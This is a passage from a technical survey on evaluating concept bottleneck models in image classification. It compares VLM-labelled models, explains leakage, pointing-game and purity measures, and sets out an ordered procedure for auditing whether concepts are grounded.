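Debole and colleagues compared an ordinary CBM with four that learned from VLMs, giving all five the same concept list for each dataset. The Shapes3d task is to find a red pill-shaped object in rendered scenes. The CelebA task is to predict the recorded gender in photographs of faces from attributes such as "bald". LaBo uses CLIP's ratings directly as concept scores. Each cell gives the F1 score for classes, which combines precision and recall, followed by the score for concepts.

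| Model and source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, true or human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM, yes-or-no answers from LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

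The label-free CBM matched or nearly matched the ordinary CBM at predicting the class on all three datasets, but its concepts were far worse. On CelebA, all four VLM-trained models predicted the class at least as well as the ordinary CBM but had worse concepts.

Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, for which guessing gives 0.5, so an average of 0.17 would mean that the model ranked most images backwards. The scores would make more sense as areas under the precision-recall curve, where guessing gives the share of images that have the concept. The ordinary CBM has a large lead either way, but a value such as 0.25 can't be compared with AUCs from other work.

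VLG-CBM's good result on CUB may also overstate how well Grounding DINO recognises concepts. The detector's labels had a precision of 97% and a recall of 90% on CUB, but both were around 55% on CelebA. If the experiment kept VLG-CBM's class-specific prompts, the detector had little chance to report an attribute that the species lacks. The prompt for LLaVA likewise included the image's class. To measure how well a VLM recognises concepts, an evaluator should query it about every concept and withhold the class.

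Leakage was high for some models and close to zero for others. On CUB, it was lowest for the CLIP-based models with the worst concepts, but this isn't evidence in their favor, because CUB's class-level labels leave hardly any extra information for a leakage measure to detect.

### Which tests still work

Some tests need no true concept labels for the task images, though they need other things.

| Test | What it needs |
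|---|---|
| Random concept layer or irrelevant concept names | Class labels |
| Keeping only the top concepts | The trained model |
| Exchanging detectors between models | Several trained models and class labels |
| Fixed rule from concepts to classes | A reliable description of each class, and class labels |
| Telling concept images from task images | Unlabelled images from both sets |
| Masking with matched controls | Images known to show the concept, with its location |
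| Matched edits | People to check the edits |
| Concept accuracy, CTL and ICL, correlation of label errors, correction with true values | True concept labels |

Keeping only the top concepts for each class is a quick and informative test for models with long concept lists. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class on CUB, 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's changed. An explanation that lists five concepts for either model therefore leaves out much of what determines the predicted class. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, because it had already been trained with that limit.

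The fixed rule is worth trying wherever a field guide or medical manual describes the classes. With birds, however, a model could also satisfy the rule by identifying the species and then looking up its concepts.

Tapli and colleagues propose checking the concept list before training. They convert the VLM's ratings for an image into probabilities across the concepts and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. The check can identify a list that doesn't suit the images, but it doesn't test whether the ratings are right, so a VLM that confidently reports clouds in every sky would do well. Alshami and colleagues use a separate set of measures for CBMs that discover their concepts without supervision.

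Of these tests, matched edits are the most useful for testing grounding, because the edit determines the right answer even if nobody has labelled the rest of the dataset. Human checks of the edits matter even more for these models than for an ordinary CBM, because a VLM labelled the training data for many of them.

A modest sample of human labels is enough to run the tests in the last row of the table. Labeling 200 images for one concept gives an estimate of the VLM's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. Most concepts are absent from most images, so the sample should include enough images on which the VLM answered "yes". The annotators shouldn't see the VLM's answers.

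## Combining the tests and reading their disagreements

A model can pass one test and fail another, so an evaluator learns most from running several tests on the same model. Alshami and colleagues did this with six CBMs on three datasets. All six use a ResNet-50 as their image network, and each result is an average over three training runs.

### The models and the new measures

Three of the models pass soft concepts to the label predictor: an ordinary jointly trained CBM, a CEM and a minimal CBM (MCBM). The MCBM adds noise and an extra loss term to keep other information out of each concept's score. The other three models pass hard concepts. AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another, and the two stochastic CBMs learn how concepts vary together, separately for each image in SCBM-A and once for the whole dataset in SCBM-G.

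The datasets are CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. PartImageNet has 158 classes and 40 concepts, all parts, such as "snake head". The version of Pascal-Part used has 20 classes and 89 parts, with only one annotated object per photograph.

The benchmark reuses the leakage score CTL and the substitution scores S+ and S−, and adds measures of where the evidence lies and how distinct the concepts are. The energy pointing game (EPG) takes an attribution map and computes

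EPG = positive attribution inside the annotated region / positive attribution in the whole image

A map spread evenly over the photograph would score the region's share of the image, which is a useful baseline.

Semantic coherence measures whether a concept's maps highlight similar-looking things in different photographs. For each photograph that shows the concept, the program averages the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, giving more weight to the highlighted areas. The score is the mean cosine similarity between these averages. A model that used the head to score every wing concept could still get a high coherence score.

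Purity measures whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. For true concept i and predicted concept j,

VIᵢⱼ = H(cᵢ | ĉⱼ) + H(ĉⱼ | cᵢ)

Aᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + VIᵢⱼ)

The variation of information (VI) between two variables is zero when each determines the other, which makes their agreement A equal to 1. Purity is the difference between a true concept's highest and second-highest agreement, averaged over all true concepts.

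Even a perfect detector cannot reach a purity of 1. If two unrelated concepts each occur in 20% of images, they have a VI of 1.44 bits and an agreement of 0.41, so purity is at most 0.59. If the two concepts instead differ in only 4% of images, the limit falls to 0.31, so low purity can come from the dataset.

The last measure, output completeness, deletes concepts from the concept layer in order of their effect on the true class. The deletion score is roughly the average class accuracy over these deletions. A low score means that the prediction depends on a few concepts.

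### What the six models scored

The EPG values in the table use Grad-CAM maps.

| Measure | Dataset | AR-CBM | SCBM-A | SCBM-G | CBM | CEM | MCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | CUB | 72% | 73% | 73% | 70% | 73% | 74% |
| | PartImageNet | 9% | 10% | 10% | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| | Pascal-Part | 58% | 70% | 52% | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Concept accuracy | CUB | 96% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 72% |
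| | PartImageNet | 98% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| | Pascal-Part | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 77% |
| EPG | CUB | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | PartImageNet | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| | Pascal-Part | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Semantic coherence | CUB | 49% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% | 46% |
| S+ | SUB | 33.9 | 33.9 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
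| S− | SUB | 50.2 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 61.2 | 52.3 | 58.9 |
| Deletion score | CUB | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The hard models had higher purity than the soft ones and almost no leakage.

The concept accuracies are less impressive when compared with those of a detector that always answers "absent". The published part counts imply that this detector would be about 92% accurate on PartImageNet and 91% on Pascal-Part. On CUB it would be about 80% accurate. The MCBM had lower concept accuracy than this detector on two datasets, even though it predicted the class more accurately than the other models. Its cut-off between "yes" and "no" may be in the wrong place, which could be checked with a measure that doesn't use a cut-off.

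The EPG values also need to be compared with those of a map that spreads attribution evenly over the image. In Pascal-Part, where the average part covers about 5.4% of the image, the maps were hardly more concentrated on the named part than an even map would be. In PartImageNet, where the average part covers about 7.3%, they scored 1.5 to 2.4 times as high as an even map would. CUB's higher values are not evidence of better grounding, because the mask sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for CUB are those of whole birds, which cover about 12% of the image. An EPG of 0.40 there probably means that 40% of the attribution fell on the bird, which doesn't show whether it fell on the crown or the wing.

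The CEM's accuracy averaged 47% during the deletion test, nearly two thirds of its original 73%, while no other model averaged more than 11%. This fits the earlier evidence that a CEM's vectors contain species information beyond their displayed probabilities. Explaining a CEM's prediction by listing its top few concepts therefore leaves out much of what supports it.

The benchmark also covers five models that discover their concepts without labels. Because there are no correct answers to compare against, it measures whether a concept's 15 highest-scoring images fall into visually distinct groups, which would suggest that the concept mixes several meanings. In a study with 45 people and 60 concepts, this measure correlated with human judgements at 0.51, compared with 0.18 for an older measure based on written descriptions. Neither measure tests whether a name given to the concept afterwards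 is right.

### Why the CEM's substitution score fell

All six models reported the attribute that SUB had removed more often than the one it had added, by 8 to 18 percentage points. The ordinary CBM's result was close to the original study's, with S+ and S− summing to 89.4 in the rerun, compared with 88.3 for the joint CBM that Bader and colleagues tested.

The CEM's result did not repeat. Both of its scores fell, with S− dropping from 87.2 to 52.3. Chance differences between training runs cannot explain a 35-point drop, because the standard deviation of the CEM's S− across runs was 4.7 points.

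The choice of image network is also unlikely to explain why the CEM in the first SUB study matched only 81.3% of CUB's labels, compared with 96% in the rerun. In the original CEM paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a ResNet-34 for birds and found that a smaller ResNet-18 performed slightly worse but didn't change the ranking of models.

Differences in training are a more likely explanation, although the known ones do not point to a specific setting. The original CEM recipe gives concepts a weight of 5 in the loss and adjusts for the rarity of "present" labels. That adjustment should make a model answer "present" more often and so lower S−, but the first study found a high S−. When Alshami and colleagues lowered the concept weight, S− generally rose and S+ fell. Changing the weight could therefore explain a higher S−, but not a CEM with higher values for both.

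How closely a model fits the class-level labels explains the S− values better. In the first study, the only two detectors with more than 95% concept accuracy had S− values of 52 and 54, while the eight less accurate ones ranged from 67 to 100. In the rerun, the five models with 95–96% accuracy had S− values between 50 and 61. The CEM was among the less accurate detectors in the first study but among these five in the rerun. Its early lead on SUB therefore probably came from how that particular model was trained, and is weak evidence about CEMs in general.

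The MCBM is an exception to this pattern, and its results are also unstable. Its average S+ was 32.9 with a standard deviation of 18.2 across three runs, so a single run could make it look like the best or the worst model on the benchmark.

### When attribution methods rank models differently

Alshami and colleagues computed the pointing scores with three attribution methods, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient. Guided Grad-CAM combines the coarse Grad-CAM map with a detailed map of pixel sensitivities. Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the concept score's sensitivity to that pixel. On CUB, the same CEM scored 0.40 with Grad-CAM, 0.68 with Guided Grad-CAM and 0.29 with Input×Gradient.

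The difference in level matters because the three methods also rank the models differently. On CUB, the MCBM came last with both forms of Grad-CAM but tied for first with Input×Gradient.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient | Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| PartImageNet | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pascal-Part | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.26 |

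The table gives the rank correlations between the methods. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only one of the nine correlations is that high, and it compares two methods that share a component.

On PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, no method placed more than a quarter of the attribution on the named part for any model. The scores still support this general conclusion, but not the claim that one design is better grounded than another. To compare designs, an evaluator should mask or edit the images instead.

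### How a model can have no leakage and no grounding

The hard CBMs had almost no leakage, yet they missed about two thirds of the new attributes in SUB and reported the old attribute in about half of the images. These results are compatible because CTL, the leakage measure, counts only information about the class beyond what the concept labels contain. With class-level labels, a hard score can hardly contain more information about the class than the labels do.

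The species determines each label, so the label's information about the species equals its whole entropy, I(c; y) = H(c). Suppose that a hard score answers "present" as often as the label does. It then has the same entropy as the label, and it cannot share more information with the species than it contains:

I(ĉ; y) ≤ H(ĉ) = H(c) = I(c; y)

CTL is therefore zero whether the score depends on the crown, the wings or the background. For a concept present in 20% of images, the limit for a hard score is 0.72 bits, while identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits. A soft score can exceed 0.72 bits because it can take more than two values. Zero leakage in a hard CBM on CUB thus follows almost entirely from the labels and the score format.

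Attribution maps also indicate that hard concepts do little for grounding. Hard CBMs scored between 10% and 28% on Huang and colleagues' Concept Trustworthiness Score, about the same as ordinary CBMs.

### How 12% worth of concepts supports 70% accuracy

On PartImageNet, a classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts was right about 12% of the time. The hard CBMs reached 9–10%, close to what their concepts allow. The soft CBMs had nearly the same concept accuracy as the hard ones, but their class accuracy was 71–75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary classifier.

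The list of concepts explains the low figure. Its 40 parts belong to 11 types of object, such as quadrupeds, snakes and cars. All four-legged animals share the same head, body, feet and tail concepts, so the concepts don't distinguish them. If the 158 classes were equally common, a classifier given only the type of object would be right 7% of the time (11/158). Differences in which parts are visible raise accuracy a little.

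About 60 points of the soft models' accuracy must therefore come from information that the yes-or-no concepts do not contain. The leakage scores support this, since the soft models leaked more here than on CUB and leaked most when the concept loss had the lowest weight.

Someone who mainly needs the right class would prefer the soft models, and the argument that leakage can be benign when a concept list is incomplete applies to this dataset. But "quadruped head, quadruped body, quadruped foot" doesn't explain why the model chose one four-legged animal over another, even if each score is accurate and grounded. Adding concepts that separate the classes, such as coat pattern or ear shape, would help more than a better detector for the existing 40 concepts.

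### What the combined risk score hides

Alshami and colleagues combine three of their measures into an intervention risk, intended to indicate how unreliable corrections by users would be:

risk = CTL + (1 − EPG) + (1 − purity)

They call it a heuristic that does not replace the separate results, and suggest that evaluators with a particular use in mind choose their own weights before testing.

Equal weights can hide which fault a model has. Suppose one model has a CTL of 0.3, an EPG of 0.6 and a purity of 0.5, while another has values of 0, 0.3 and 0.5. Both have a risk of 1.2, but they need different repairs because a correction in the first may remove hidden information that the label predictor needs, while the main problem in the second may be that scores depend on the wrong part of the image.

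Some parts can also vary more than others for reasons unrelated to the model. Switching from Grad-CAM to Guided Grad-CAM would lower the ordinary CBM's risk on CUB by 0.37 and the CEM's by 0.27. In the earlier purity example with unrelated concepts, even a perfect detector would have a risk of at least 0.41. Hard CBMs have an advantage on CUB because their leakage is nearly zero regardless of what they respond to.

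The strongest objection to the combined risk score is that it includes no interventions. Parisini and colleagues consider performance under intervention the only robust indicator of a CBM's interpretability, and they tested their leakage scores against it. The combined risk score needs the same check. Until that is done, an evaluator interested in corrections should correct some concept predictions and measure the change in accuracy.

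### Which datasets allow which tests

| Dataset | Concept labels for each image | Part regions | Concepts that vary independently | Realism | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Yes, but noisy | Part centres and bird outlines | Not with class-level labels | Photographs | No |
| PartImageNet and Pascal-Part | Yes, for parts | Part outlines | Rarely, since parts follow the type of object | Photographs | No |
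| TravelingBirds | As in CUB | Same cut-out birds as CUB | Background only | Birds pasted onto photographs | Possible with new pasting |
| SUB | For the replaced attribute | No | One attribute at a time | Realistic generated images | No |
| synCUB | For the edited attributes | Part centres from CUB, after checking | One attribute at a time | Edited photographs | Yes |
| synCOCO | Yes, for objects | Object outlines | Objects removed but not replaced | Edited photographs | Yes |
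| FunnyBirds | Exact | Exact | Yes, with new combinations of parts | Cartoon birds | Yes |
| Rendered shapes | Exact | Exact | Yes | Simple 3D scenes | Yes |

None of these datasets combines unedited photographs, accurate regions and independently varying concepts. SUB and synCUB are the better choice for a model already trained on CUB, since the rendered datasets usually require training a new model. Alshami and colleagues say the shortage of datasets with class labels, concepts and regions limits their benchmark.

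### An order for auditing one model

The following order puts cheap tests first and uses their results as baselines for the expensive ones.

1. State the claim. Decide which concepts users will read, whether they will also correct them, and what result would count as failure. Report the full list of concepts, including any that the later tests leave out.
2. Check the labels. Report the accuracy of a class lookup and of answering "absent" every time beside the model's concept accuracy, and give separate figures for present and absent concepts. Add the AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off. Among the models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on workers' answers, the CEM was more accurate than the model restricted to small patches (79.8% against 74.8%) but had a lower AUC (66.6% against 70.2%).
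3. Test the concept layer. Report the class accuracy of the whole model, of a probe on the displayed scores, of the same probe on rounded scores and of a classifier given the true concepts. Then report the change in accuracy after one, two, five and all corrections. For a post-hoc CBM, include the random-layer control that Schmalwasser and colleagues used.
4. Mask the named parts. Report how far each score falls, how far it falls after a matched control mask, and the difference. If attribution maps are part of the evidence, report at least two methods and the score of an even map.
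5. Break the correlations. Report S+ and S− together, the rate at which the model reports a third attribute from the same group, and its results on generated birds with their usual attributes. Train the model several times if possible and give the spread.
6. Edit photographs in matched pairs. Report the adjusted change for the target edit and for the rival cue, a confidence interval based on whole photographs, and the share of faulty edits. These edits give the most direct evidence about grounding, so an evaluator with little time should keep this step and reduce the number of concepts.
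7. Test the model with people if the claim is that it helps them. Report their accuracy without the model, with its class prediction alone and with the concepts.

The last comparison matters because concepts may add little to the class prediction. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer and 83% with its concepts as well. The gain from adding concepts was too small to distinguish from chance. But on emails that the model misclassified, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

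An evaluator should run the image tests even if the concept layer fails, because a grounded score can describe the picture correctly without explaining the class. The table shows how to read the main combinations of results.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Concept accuracy is high but no better than a class lookup | Grounding remains untested |
| Scores follow the target edits, but a probe on them is far less accurate than the model | The scores describe the image but do not fully explain the class |
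| Leakage is near zero, but target edits matter no more than control edits | The class may depend on the displayed scores, but there is no evidence that the scores depend on the named features |
| Masking the crown lowers "blue crown", but recolouring it does not | The score depends on the region, with no sign that it depends on the colour |
| Both the crown edit and the wing edit change "blue crown" | Grounding is partial, and the two changes show how much each feature matters |
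| S+ is low, and the model also misses usual attributes in generated birds | The generated images may be at fault, so edited photographs should decide |
| Corrections lower accuracy, and so does replacing scores with the model's own rounded answers | The label predictor relies on exact score values or cannot handle rounded ones |
| Scores follow target edits but not rival or control edits, a probe on them matches the model's accuracy, and small corrections help | Users have good grounds to read and correct the tested concepts |

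Different concepts in one model will often fit different rows. Reporting how many concepts fit each row is more useful than averaging the concepts' scores, because a user who relies on "blue crown" needs to know that concept's score, and a good average could come mostly from concepts about bills and eyes.
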